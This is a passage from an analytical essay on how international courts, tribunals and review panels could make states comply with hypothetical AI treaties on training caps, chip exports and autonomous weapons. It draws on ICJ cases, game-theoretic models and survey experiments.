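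A state does not legally need a ruling before taking countermeasures either, but acting without one is risky. If it was wrong about the breach, its countermeasure is unlawful, and even if it was right, the countermeasure must be proportionate. In 1989 Hungary abandoned work on a dam project it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, which responded by diverting most of the Danube. The ICJ held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate. A prior ruling would have settled only whether Hungary had broken the treaty.

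Bringing a case can also restrict the claimant. Under the Commission's articles, a state must suspend its countermeasures once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both parties. The claimant can therefore keep withholding chips during the case if the training run is still going, but must resume deliveries once the run has halted, unless the accused state is obstructing the proceedings in bad faith. A complaint to a review body that cannot bind anyone does not trigger this rule, so a claimant that wants to keep up the pressure may prefer such a body.

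Many of the most likely responses need no legal justification. A state that never promised to sell chips can refuse to sell them, and any state can expel diplomats whenever it likes.

A treaty can require parties to obtain a ruling before they retaliate. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to wait for authorisation before they suspend trade concessions in a dispute. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets a party begin Protective Actions without the Council's permission.

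### Leaving the treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows states to respond to a material breach by suspending or ending the treaty. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other party may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A single party can suspend its own obligations without that agreement if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as a secret training run above the treaty's cap probably would.

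The state has to give written notice with its reasons and normally wait three months. It does not need a ruling, but the breach must already have happened. Hungary declared the dam treaty terminated in May 1992, citing Czechoslovakia's plan to divert the Danube. Czechoslovakia did not divert the river until October, so the court found the termination premature and the treaty stayed in force.

A ruling of material breach would therefore make withdrawal much easier to defend, but the claimant may not want to withdraw. The arbitrators found France in material breach, but New Zealand had little to gain from ending an agreement that obliged France to confine its agents. If China exceeded an agreed cap on training, the United States could lawfully stop observing the cap, but the world would then have no cap. A finding of a lesser breach, such as a late notice, would give the aggrieved state less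 justification for withdrawing.

### Other governments and national courts

A judgment binds only the parties to the case, but if another state formally intervenes to argue about the meaning of a treaty, the court's interpretation binds that state too.

Still, a ruling can change what other governments are taken to know. A state is responsible for helping another to break a rule that binds them both if it knows what the help is for. Suppose one party to a training cap sells chips to another. The seller might plausibly say it thought its customer was running a weather service, but it could hardly use that defence for the next shipment after a ruling that the customer's data centre had broken the cap. Intelligence could also give the seller the required knowledge, but knowledge of a published ruling is easier to prove.

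National courts vary in the effect they give to international rulings. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court told German judges to take account of the ICJ's interpretation of a treaty on consular help for foreign prisoners. Two years later the US Supreme Court held that a judgment Mexico had won under the same treaty did not bind American courts, because Congress had not made it enforceable.

A lawsuit is more likely to target a chip export licence than an army. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because of a clear risk of serious violations of the law of war, although no international court had ruled that Israel had committed any. The Dutch Supreme Court later replaced the ban with an instruction to reassess the licence. Campaigners could bring a similar case over chips without an international ruling, but having one would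 save them from proving the foreign breach from scratch.

### Judgments, opinions and findings

The same sentence, "this conduct breaches the treaty", has a different legal weight depending on who issues it.

| | Judgment or award | Advisory opinion | Review body's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The parties, in that case | Nobody, unless a treaty makes it decisive | Usually nobody, though the treaty may attach consequences |
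| What it usually decides | Whether a named state broke a rule | What the law is | Whether a named state met its treaty duties |
| Effect of pending proceedings on countermeasures | The claimant must suspend them if the breach has stopped | None | None, unless the body can bind the parties |

An advisory opinion can carry more weight than its formal status suggests. In 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius had been unlawful. Two years later a chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal relied on that opinion to hear a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives, although Britain still claimed the islands. Foster (2025) describes how the ICJ's climate opinion set out the obligations of states and the legal consequences of a breach. A similar opinion on autonomous weapons could settle most of the legal questions in a later complaint, so the complaining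 state would mainly have to prove the facts. States can also agree in advance to be bound by an opinion. Under a 1946 convention, the UN and its members must accept the court's opinion as decisive when they disagree about the organisation's immunities.

The weight of a finding depends on who made it and what question it answers. In the 2010 case about the expelled Guinean businessman, the ICJ said it should give "great weight" to the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the treaty the committee supervises. In 2021 it rejected another expert committee's interpretation of the racial discrimination convention. Judges would probably give more weight to AI inspectors' findings about what a cluster had been running than to their interpretation of the treaty.

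### Orders before judgment

A court can issue provisional measures, which are orders to protect the parties' rights until it decides the case. The English text of the ICJ's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice. For decades, lawyers disagreed about whether states had to obey them.

In the LaGrand case, the ICJ settled in 2001 that its provisional orders are binding. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a killing during a bank robbery, without telling them that they could contact their consulate. Arizona had already executed Karl when Germany sued in March 1999, and it planned to execute Walter the next day. Within about a day, the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona carried it out anyway. The court later held that the United States had violated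 the order.

A week-long training run would end years before a judgment, but LaGrand suggests the court can act within a day when it has to. It could order the accused state to pause the run and preserve its logs.

If the state ignored the order, it would commit a separate breach that is much easier to prove than the original one. In January 2024 the ICJ found that Russia had violated a provisional order by keeping its ban on the Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars. The court also found that the ban itself had not been shown to violate the racial discrimination convention. A court could likewise find that a government had violated such an order by destroying its logs, even if nobody proved what the chips had been doing.

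To obtain provisional measures, a claimant must show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it relies on are plausible and that it faces irreparable harm before judgment. In 2006 Argentina asked for an order to halt construction of the pulp mills but failed to show irreparable harm. The court warned Uruguay that it was building at its own risk, and four years later let the finished mill stand. A state that has only a satellite photograph of a suspicious building may also struggle to show irreparable harm.

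### Rulings that come too late

A declaration may change nothing. New Zealand raised this objection about two officers who were already home, and it would be stronger for a model that someone has already copied. It was strongest in Bosnia's case against Serbia. The ICJ awarded a declaration but no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, because nobody had shown that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent them.

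Judges sometimes accept the objection and decline to rule. Britain had administered the Northern Cameroons, a strip of West Africa, under an agreement with the UN. In February 1961 its inhabitants voted to join Nigeria, and the UN ended the agreement on 1 June. Two days earlier, the Republic of Cameroon had asked the ICJ only to declare that Britain had broken the agreement, not to undo the vote or award compensation. In 1963 the court refused by ten votes to five, because a judgment must be able to affect the parties' existing rights or obligations, and this one could not. In 1974 it dropped the cases about French nuclear tests in the Pacific for a related reason, after France said it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

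An accused AI power could try either route, by promising to stop or by leaving the agreement and arguing that a ruling would no longer have any purpose. The Rainbow Warrior arbitrators answered the second argument well when they found that New Zealand's claim for the earlier breach survived the expiry of the treaty duty. A claimant should therefore ask for reparation as well as a declaration, and drafters should state that the tribunal can decide on past breaches after a party leaves.

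Declarations can also have practical effects, as in the 1933 Eastern Greenland case that McIntyre discusses. The court declared Norway's occupation of the territory unlawful and invalid. Norway withdrew its claim, and Denmark never had to ask for reparation. The declaration was useful because the two governments disagreed about legal title, which a court can settle by saying who holds it. But a court cannot eliminate a trained model by declaring it unlawful.

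A declaration on AI would therefore be most useful where the parties disagree about what a rule means and expect to remain bound by it. They might disagree, for example, about whether further training of an existing model counts towards the cap, or whether an officer who approves a list of targets in the evening makes a human decision about an attack at dawn. In the Northern Cameroons case, the court accepted that a declaration about the meaning of a treaty still in force has continuing use. If a tribunal ruled after the clash at sea that approving the list in the evening was not enough, the ship would still be damaged, but both navies would know that an officer had to approve the next attack when it happened.

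## Models of why an unenforced ruling might matter

Even when both navies know what the rule requires, either may still break it. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several reasons why a state might follow a ruling that nobody can enforce. Most of their explanations use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theoretic model can show that, under stated assumptions, a court without enforcement powers could change what states do, but not how often those assumptions hold.

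Guzman argues in *International tribunals* that a tribunal's role is to promote compliance with the underlying rule. By that standard, rulings have failed if a state pays every award but keeps breaking the treaty.

### Two boats in a strait

In 1872 an arbitral panel ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by the Alabama, a British-built ship that had served the Confederacy in the American Civil War. The panel had no means of collecting the money, but Britain paid. *Adjudicating in anarchy* (Ginsburg and McAdams, 2004) opens with this case and explains it, and others like it, as coordination between states that may disagree about who should get something but agree that the worst result is a fight over it.

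Suppose a treaty says that boats steered by software must keep clear of boats under human control. Countries A and B both send uncrewed patrol boats through the same strait. An officer watches A's boats by video link, while B's boats follow a route an officer approved that morning. Both governments say their boats are under human control and so have the right of way. When a boat from A meets a boat from B, each can hold its course or turn away. The table shows the payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first.

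| | B holds course | B turns away |
|---|---|---|
| A holds course | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A turns away | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold course, A does better to turn away, because 1 is more than 0. If A expects B to turn away, A does better to hold course, because 3 is more than 2. B faces the same choice. Game theorists call this Hawk-Dove, or Chicken. It has two stable outcomes, and in each, one side holds course and the other turns away. The players can't tell from the payoffs which one to expect. If they have to guess, the only stable pattern is for each to hold course half the time. The boats then collide in a quarter of their encounters, and each country averages 1.5.

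Now a tribunal rules that approving a route in the morning isn't human control, so B must keep clear. B then expects A's boats to hold course, so turning away gets B 1 rather than 0. B is worse off than when both sides were guessing, but it obeys. It will do so as long as it thinks A is more likely than not to hold course, even if it neither respects the tribunal nor fears a penalty. The ruling has become a focal point, an outcome that each side expects because it thinks the other expects it too.

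The same numbers may explain why B would have accepted the tribunal beforehand. The winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1, so B expects to gain from going to the tribunal if it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in four. B would therefore still benefit from a tribunal somewhat biased toward A, but not from one that always ruled for A.

Ginsburg and McAdams apply this mainly to territory, where they think the game fits as long as the states would lose much more by fighting than the land is worth. States develop conventions, such as deferring to whoever possessed the land first, and these keep the peace until a dispute arises in which the convention or the facts are unclear. A ruling can then help by clarifying what the convention means or by giving the parties new information about what happened. The patrol boats need a clearer convention, while a dispute about whether an officer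 was watching the screen would need new information.

The simplest example in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) is a government that announces "Drive on the right" and sets no penalty. Drivers obey because each expects the others to. McAdams says the theory needs testing, and he and Janice Nadler later tested it in the laboratory (*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, 2005).

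In the bare model, a coin toss would settle the right of way as well as a ruling, and without years of hearings, if both sides had agreed to it. But B's admirals would have to explain to their government why they were giving way because of a coin toss. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, argues that people can use justice as a criterion for choosing one stable outcome among several, so that it affects even selfish players. A reasoned judgment by impartial judges is more likely to look just than a coin toss.

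A more serious difficulty is that others can also shape what A and B expect. B can announce that it rejects the ruling and will hold course. If A believes this, A does better to turn away, and B's defiance becomes the focal point. B's courts or a powerful ally could also contradict the tribunal. The model predicts compliance only if the ruling shapes expectations more than these other statements do, and it doesn't explain when that will happen.

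### When one side would rather collide

Suppose A armours its boats, so that a collision now leaves it with 1.5 instead of 0. A then does better to hold course whatever B does, because it gets 1.5 rather than 1 if B also holds course, and 3 rather than 2 if B turns away. A would ignore a ruling for B, so B turns away to avoid the crash whichever side the tribunal favours. If the tribunal rules for A, an observer might credit the judges with an outcome that the armour caused.

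If B armours its boats too, both hold course and get 1.5 each, although each would get 2 if both turned away. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. According to McAdams, changing what people expect is enough to solve a coordination problem, but cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires different payoffs. A ruling without a penalty does not change the payoffs.

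The effect of a ruling depends on whether a government would rather give way than fight. Ginsburg and McAdams treat the use of force as a limit on what the ICJ can do, which is discouraging for an agreement on weapons.

### Judges who keep a record

A ruling can change payoffs indirectly if it changes how everyone else treats the loser. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a model of this based on the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval traders. In their model, the trading community is large and any two traders seldom meet. Fear of a bad reputation would keep traders honest if everybody knew how everybody else had behaved, but collecting all that information would cost too much.

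A judge who keeps a record makes it much easier for traders to find out who has cheated and not paid damages. Before a deal, each trader asks the judge whether the other still owes money on an earlier judgment, and refuses to deal if so. Only traders who asked may complain later, which gives everyone a reason to ask. If a trader cheats, the judge awards damages. The judge can't seize the cheater's goods, but records any failure to pay.

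Say a merchant makes 1 on each honest deal, could make an extra 3 by cheating once, and expects to make ten more deals at the fairs. If the judge orders him to hand back the 3, he pays, because refusing would cost him deals worth 10. Since he would give back what he gained by cheating, he might as well be honest. But if he plans to retire after two more deals, he keeps the 3, because refusing would cost him only 2.

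The model is logically sound, but its famous historical example is in doubt. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private judges relying on reputation, enforced contracts at the fairs. If they are right, the fairs don't show that reputation was enough to uphold contracts without force.

Penalties are also less clear for states than for traders. In the model, nobody deals with a merchant who owes money, but a government with a poor record on one treaty may still find willing partners for the next. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (2011) criticizes arguments about states for often relying on "a vague estimation of 'reputational costs.'" The United States and China also hardly need a judge to tell them about each other, since each watches the other constantly. The record would mostly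 inform third countries, such as those that sell chips or manufacturing equipment and have weaker intelligence services.

Carrubba and Gabel, in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, consider states that have joined a regime to solve a shared problem, and a court that can rule against them but cannot enforce its rulings. In Carrubba's account, the members gain if all of them comply, but compliance is occasionally so burdensome at home for one member that the others would do better to excuse it. A government fighting off a cyberattack, for example, might miss a deadline for reporting an AI incident. The others may wreck the treaty over an accident if they punish every lapse, but everyone will claim an emergency if lapses are always forgiven. The court hears the excuse and tells them whether to accept it. The accused government then complies because it expects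 the others to punish a breach that the court did not excuse.

If a court without enforcement powers expects the other members to tolerate defiance of its ruling, it may rule for the accused government to avoid being publicly ignored. Its compliance record would then look good partly because it had avoided rulings that governments would have ignored. In an AI agreement, the court would be most tempted to do this when the accused was China or the United States.

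### How far a finding should change anyone's mind

Third countries can learn something from a panel only if it is more likely to condemn the guilty than the innocent. Suppose that, before any hearing, they think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has broken a limit on training. The panel condemns 80 percent of states that are in breach and 5 percent of those that aren't.

In 100 such cases, 20 of the accused states would be guilty and 80 innocent. The panel would condemn 16 of the guilty states and 4 of the innocent ones. Since 16 of the 20 condemned states would be guilty, a finding of breach should raise belief in a state's guilt from 20 percent to 80 percent.

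Now suppose a second panel is careless, or wants to look tough, and wrongly condemns 30 percent of innocent states. It still condemns 16 guilty states, but also 24 innocent ones, so its finding raises belief that a state is in breach only to 40 percent. Suppose also that a government would stop selling chips to a state if it thought a breach more likely than not. It would act on the first panel's finding and disregard the second's, though both panels catch the same share of violators.

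A government's prior belief also matters. If an ally of the accused state had put the chance of a breach at only 2 percent, the careful panel's finding should raise that estimate to about 25 percent. The ally could thus take the panel seriously and still reasonably doubt its conclusion.

How much an acquittal should change belief depends more on how rarely the panel misses guilty states than on how rarely it condemns innocent ones. The reverse is true of a condemnation. The careful panel would clear 76 innocent states and miss 4 guilty ones, so an acquittal should lower belief in a breach from 20 percent to 5 percent. An acquittal by the careless panel should still lower it to about 7 percent, because that panel also misses only 4 guilty states. If the accused can veto any finding against itself, as the United States and China could under the MIRI draft, an acquittal provides no information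 and belief should stay at 20 percent.

All this assumes that the panel knows something the other governments don't. If it has only the satellite photographs they have already seen, the 20 percent already reflects that evidence, and they shouldn't count it again because a panel has endorsed it. This favours panels that can send inspectors. Dai points out that treaties gather information in very different ways, such as through the routine and special inspections of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. She adds that much of the theory assumes institutions supply information on compliance but doesn't specify how.

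### Punishing together

Governments that are sure of a breach may still do nothing if each is afraid of acting alone. Suppose three countries supply the advanced chips that a violator needs for a banned training run. If all three stop selling, the run ends, which is worth 6 to each. Stopping costs each supplier 2 in lost sales. If even one keeps selling, the violator buys everything from that one, and each of the others loses 2 for nothing.

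A supplier that joins gets 4 if both the others join and loses 2 otherwise. It therefore expects to gain from joining only if it thinks the chance that both will join is above one in three. If it thinks each of the others is 50 percent likely to join, and that they decide independently, the chance of both joining is 25 percent, so it keeps selling. If it thinks each is 80 percent likely to join, the chance of both is 64 percent, so it stops.

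All three suppliers might have been sure of the breach from the start, based on their own intelligence, and still have kept selling because none knew what the others believed or would do. A public finding gives them a shared moment to act, and each knows that the others have read it too. Sending each government the same evidence in a confidential letter would do less, because no supplier could be sure the others had received it. This is a reason for a treaty to require publication, which the MIRI draft does not do.

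*Courts as Coordinators* (Johns 2012) formally models a court whose ruling binds nobody and reveals no private information, and where the parties can bargain before and after the ruling. The ruling works by coordinating punishment by other states. States with no stake in the dispute join in so that the court will still be useful when they have a case of their own. This explains why a distant country would give up sales over a dispute between others, provided it expects to need the court one day. A chip exporter with no frontier AI of its own might well expect that, but a country that relies on the violator for protection might prefer to stay on good terms with it.

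But the bad outcome is still possible after a finding. If each supplier expects the others to ignore the ruling, each is right to ignore it too, so a court that nobody has ever backed may stay that way. A different problem arises if the violator would have to stop even with one supplier still selling, because each supplier would then like to be the one that keeps selling while the others lose sales. Johns (2017), in *The Design of Enforcement*, argues that such collective action problems drive decisions about enforcement. Even when a finding identifies who broke the treaty, somebody still has to settle who bears the cost of responding.

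### Are most breaches honest?

All the models so far assume that states break rules when they benefit from doing so. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, rejects that assumption for most treaties and became the founding text of the management school. It argues that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, since they helped to write them and chose to join. When states fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to carry it out, or the promised changes take time. Threats don't fix these problems; a government that lacks trained inspectors, for example, will still lack them after being threatened. The remedy, on this view, is to clarify the rule and help the state meet it. An unenforced ruling can at least clarify the rule.

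Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good and that little formal enforcement lay behind it, but disputed the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They argued that states choose which treaties to write, and often write ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Nearly all states comply with such treaties, but that is no evidence of whether they would comply with demanding ones.

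Suppose two governments plan training runs of up to 10^25 operations and sign a treaty that caps runs at 10^26. Neither ever breaks it, so a panel would have no breaches to rule on. Now suppose they sign a cap of 10^24 instead, and one of them breaks it in one year out of five. Compliance is worse under the second treaty, but that treaty changes the governments' behavior far more. It also gives each side much more to gain from cheating, so by Downs and colleagues' argument it needs more enforcement.

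During the cold war, Washington and Moscow kept to several arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. As Dai summarises their findings, Downs and colleagues showed that the expectation of punishment after any dramatic breach played an important role in some of these agreements. Each side could respond by building more missiles, so the agreements support the management school less than they might seem to. This objection seems right for demanding agreements between rivals. It is weaker for the many undemanding duties that governments still get wrong, which Chayes and Chayes probably describe accurately.

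### An unclear duty to report

Suppose the United States and China turn their incident channel into a treaty that obliges each to report "serious AI incidents" within three days. An AI agent from one country gets into a hospital network in the other, copies nothing and leaves. The agent's home government does not report the intrusion because it thinks an incident is serious only if it does damage. The other government finds the traces and suspects a rehearsal for an attack.

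The coordination model fits this case well. Each government may prefer its own definition, but both would rather share either one than have silence mistaken for hostility. A ruling that intrusions count even without damage would give them a common definition, and neither would gain much by departing from it, so no third country would have to punish anyone.

The management school's explanation also still applies, and it adds a possibility the game leaves out, that the government stayed silent because the company that ran the agent never told it. A ruling on the meaning of "serious" wouldn't fix that. The government would need a law requiring companies to report to it, and someone to read the reports.

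Downs and colleagues would rightly call this duty shallow. Two governments that obey a ruling about it have not shown that they would obey one about a training cap. Some incidents would also be harder to report than others. If an incident revealed that a secret model could break into well-defended systems, the government might prefer silence whatever its rival did, and the coordination model would fail for the same reason that the tribunal was ignored in the case of the armoured boats. A ruling could therefore make routine reports more reliable but do little to get governments to report the incidents that their rivals would most want to hear about.

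### A secret run for a decisive lead

The coordination model does not apply to a government that believes a secret training run will give it a decisive lead. That government wants to go ahead whatever its rival does, either to win the lead or to avoid falling behind. The management school's model does not apply either, since the government understands the cap and has the chips to exceed it. The law merchant model also fails, because the government thinks it will soon need other countries' goodwill much less, like the merchant who is about to retire.

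That leaves joint sanctions. Say the government values the lead at 100 and thinks the run has a 30 percent chance of achieving it, so the run is worth 30. Sanctions by all the chip suppliers would cost it 36, enough to deter it if the panel caught every breach. If the panel catches only 80 percent, the expected cost is 28.8, and the government goes ahead. If it put its chance of success at 25 percent, it would hold back. The result therefore depends on a belief about AI that nobody can check in advance. The calculation also assumes, in the panel's favor, that sanctions follow every finding and still hurt after the run succeeds, when a state with a decisive lead might be able to make the others lift them. Sanctions are more likely to work if they stop the run itself, for instance by cutting off replacement chips, but the panel would have to issue its finding early enough for that.

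The prospects improve if the government only fears that its rival is running in secret and doesn't want a lead itself. Suppose it values restraint by both sides at 5, running alone at 4, both running at 1, and holding back alone at −10. It will keep to the cap as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below one in twelve, or about 8 percent. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it will start its own run.

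In this case the information model works through acquittals. When the careful panel inspects the rival and clears it, the government's suspicion falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, and the government stays within the cap even though nobody has threatened it. This requires a panel that is good at finding hidden runs. If the panel caught only half of them, clearing the rival would leave the suspicion at nearly 12 percent, and the frightened government would start its own run anyway.

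## Experiments on how people respond to rulings

The models are based on the assumption that an announcement can change what each side expects the other to do. Governments don't take part in controlled trials, so the experimental evidence comes from students playing games for small sums of money and from members of the public (and a few officials) answering surveys about hypothetical disputes.

### A spinner and a quiz

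The game McAdams and Nadler ran in 2005 had the same structure as the meeting of the patrol boats. If one player insisted and the other yielded, the one who insisted won $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each won $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1. Each of the 95 undergraduates played about nine rounds, with a different anonymous opponent each time.

In some sessions nobody announced anything. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round to recommend which player should insist and which should yield. In the remaining sessions, a fellow student who had either won a lottery or scored well in a quiz about a recent election wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The researchers secretly told these students what to write, so that every group got the same series of recommendations. Players were free to ignore the recommendations.

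| Who announced an outcome | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Student chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Student chosen by quiz score | 76% |

Without an announcement, players happened to make the choices it would have called for 51 percent of the time. Even an announcement chosen by a spinner raised this by 14 percentage points, although following it left one player with nothing.

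It is much less clear that merit mattered. McAdams and Nadler infer that a little legitimacy helps, because the quiz winners had significantly more influence than the spinner and the lottery winners did not. But the lottery winners were only two points behind the quiz winners, a gap that could easily be chance. It seems safer to conclude that a human speaker probably has more influence than a spinner, and that the quiz added no detectable influence. Knowing some election results is also a poor substitute for a judge's qualifications. Each version of the game had only two sessions, so one unusual group of students could have shifted the figures.

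The announcements did not prevent all the clashes. If two players each independently follow the message 76 percent of the time, they both insist in about 18 percent of their encounters, compared with 25 percent if each tosses a coin. The true figure was probably lower, because players obeyed more readily when told to yield, but navies would still find it too high.

Players also came to regard obeying the announcement as fair. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of an opponent's choice at 5.3 if it followed the announcement and 4.5 if it did not. They particularly resented opponents who refused to yield after being told to. A new panel on AI incidents would have no reputation, but it might acquire some authority just by deciding which side should yield.

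### A dispute over a cat

*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) reports an experiment that used a court decision instead of a spinner. The 361 adult respondents read a story in which they had adopted a kitten, and someone stole it and sold it to an innocent buyer. They and the buyer both wanted the cat, and each had to decide whether to insist or give in. Some respondents read that no court had ever settled such a case. Others read that under an old court decision the cat belonged to the buyer, but that the police and courts would do nothing and a lawsuit would cost too much.

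In one version, if both sides insisted, the cat went to a faraway shelter that might put it down, so each side did better to give in if the other insisted. In another, it went to a responsible new owner, which made the dispute a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams and Nadler repeated the comparison with 92 law students negotiating a contract. The two sides disagreed about what a party that broke the contract should pay, and the law favoured the other side's preferred term without requiring it. The table gives the share of respondents who insisted.

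| Dispute | Law silent | Law favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, where a fight is the worst result | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, where no deal is the worst result | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

The results follow the pattern that the focal point theory predicts. An unenforced law made people back down where they feared a clash and had little or no effect where they didn't, much as a ruling would have no effect on the armoured boats. The statistical evidence for this pattern is limited, however. In the cat dispute, the law's effect did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.12). It did in the contract dispute, but each group had only about 23 students. All the choices in both disputes were hypothetical.

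Ninety-seven people said they had chosen what they thought was deserved, and they are perhaps the most interesting respondents for disputes between states. They paid almost no attention to the law, and the risk that the shelter would destroy the cat didn't sway them. Governments often talk about territory and self-defence in terms of what is deserved, too. If a navy believes it has a right to be in the strait, the fear of a collision may not make it accept a ruling that it must keep clear.

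People may cooperate more under a rule they have chosen, even in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. In an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld that McAdams and Nadler describe, groups of three decided whether to contribute to a common fund, and each player always earned more by holding back. Some groups could vote for a fine too small to change that. When players had voted for the fine, they contributed about three times as much as players who had no fine or players on whom the experimenters had imposed it. McAdams and Nadler suggest that the vote showed each player that the others meant to contribute. Ratifying a treaty might send a similar signal, though governments also ratify treaties that they expect their rivals to break.

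### Telling voters that a policy is illegal

Survey experiments test a different route to compliance, in which a ruling changes which policies the public supports and the public then pressures the government. Researchers describe a policy to all participants, tell a randomly chosen group that it breaks international law, and compare the two groups' answers.

Americans usually become more willing to change a policy after learning that it is illegal. *Public Preferences for International Law*, which reports on a Japanese experiment, reviews about a dozen US studies that found this effect. An early one was Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013). Another, by Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace (2016), concerned drone strikes, which are closer to autonomous weapons.

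In *Rulers or Rules?*, Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2020) tested whether national leaders can cancel the effect of a legal message by arguing against it. They surveyed people in the United States, Australia and India about refugee policy, where opinions are strong and some leaders openly advocate breaking the rules. A leader's support for a policy did not simply override the legal message. But Strezhnev and colleagues claim only that international law can move "some voters", which seems about right for such a partisan subject.

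Most of these experiments inform people of the law without mentioning a court ruling. *A WTO Ruling Matters* (Matsumura, 2019) tested the effect of an actual ruling in a trade dispute and found that it reduced citizens' support for their own government's non-compliance. This is encouraging for a tribunal on AI, although voters may object more to giving up a weapon than a tariff.

For weapons, the other side's behaviour probably matters more. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, found only qualified support for the idea that public opinion makes democracies obey the laws of war, and that support depended on the expectation that the enemy would obey them too. If American voters thought that China had let its drones fire without human approval, they might stop caring whether their own armed forces kept the promise reportedly made in Shenzhen. A credible panel that cleared China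 could help maintain American public support for the promise.

In surveys in France, Britain and the United States, people who read that a foreign government or rebel force obeyed the laws of war approved of it more, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also more willing to send it economic aid, but support for military intervention stayed fairly low.

### When the accused government answers

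Governments usually respond when they are accused. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) gave about 2,800 Americans two fictional news reports, one about an invasion and one about a government imprisoning its opponents. In each report, the accused government either declined to comment, denied the facts, dismissed the law as out of date, or admitted the act and pleaded special circumstances, such as an emergency caused by terrorists. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a panel of UN experts. All respondents rated four possible punishments, from public condemnation to helping the victims.

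A denial lowered support for punishment by 0.16 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and an excuse lowered it by 0.28 points. Dismissing the law had no clear effect on support, but it made respondents more certain that the government was guilty. The UN experts could fully offset the effect of a denial, but they restored only about 0.1 points of the support lost to an excuse.

In the clash at sea, the claim "an officer gave the order" is a denial. If a panel could show from the logs that no officer did, this experiment suggests that foreign opinion would swing back. "They jammed our radio, so the drone had to defend itself" is an excuse, and a panel that rejected it would probably win back only part of the lost support. Drafters could limit such excuses by deciding beforehand whether jamming ever justifies an attack without human approval.

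Respondents also learned whether the accused government had usually obeyed international law. A good excuse changed their answers about 50 percent more than this record did, which fits poorly with the model of the medieval judge who keeps a record of who has cheated.

A panel may not need much prestige to rebut a denial. Reminding people that critics had accused the UN of bias did not clearly weaken its rebuttals. An earlier version of the experiment found no consistent difference between rebuttals from UN experts and those from the Security Council. Either result could reflect a weak test, since one sentence about bias is much milder than a government's hostile campaign.

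Morse and Pratt then repeated the survey with 285 people who worked on foreign policy or defence for nine governments, including those of the United States, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. These officials responded much as the public had. That matters because officials would decide whether to stop selling chips to a violator, and most voters might never hear of the decision. But only about 2 percent of the people the researchers contacted took part, and 56 percent of the final sample were American.

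The officials may also have differed by region. Excuses swayed those from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, while denials swayed those from Asia and Africa. With so few respondents, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a panel that wanted India or Nigeria to join sanctions should concentrate on proving the facts.

### Indifference and backlash

The results are less consistent outside the United States, as *Public Preferences for International Law* acknowledges. The Swiss expect their government to keep international agreements, according to the World Trade Institute's *How do people react when countries break trade rules* (2025). But when Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree told people in Turkey about the country's legal duties to refugees, the message reduced support for accepting them. Turkey was then hosting more than three million Syrians.

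One explanation is that people support international justice more when it applies to other countries than when it applies to their own. Chapman and Chaudoin (2017), in *Public Reactions to International Legal Institutions*, ran an experiment in Kyrgyzstan, which had recently suffered serious civil violence. They asked some respondents about International Criminal Court investigations abroad and others about one at home. They argue that people become more hesitant as an investigation gets closer to them, and that victims can be as wary as perpetrators. Victims might fear, for example, that a trial will restart the fighting. Similarly, people living near the strait might prefer a quiet settlement to a public finding about who fired first.

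Nationalists often say they object to foreign judges overruling their own. Researchers tested this objection in Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and Britain with three imaginary cases, including one about a man fined for burning the Quran. They varied who won and, separately, whether a European court had overruled a national one. People cared a great deal about who won but hardly at all about which court had decided. Backlash over who won is harder to avoid by careful design, because choosing different judges won't make a ruling against a country's own navy popular there.

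Party loyalty and national identity also affect how people see a court. *Do Citizens in Backsliding Democracies Support International Courts’ Judicial Power?*, by Cheruvu and Krehbiel, used surveys in Hungary and found that attitudes to the power of European judges depended heavily on which party people supported. Nadler (2017), who had co-designed the cat dispute, later stressed that law seldom influences people in isolation, because their group identity affects their motives for obeying it. The students in her games had no national or party loyalties at stake.

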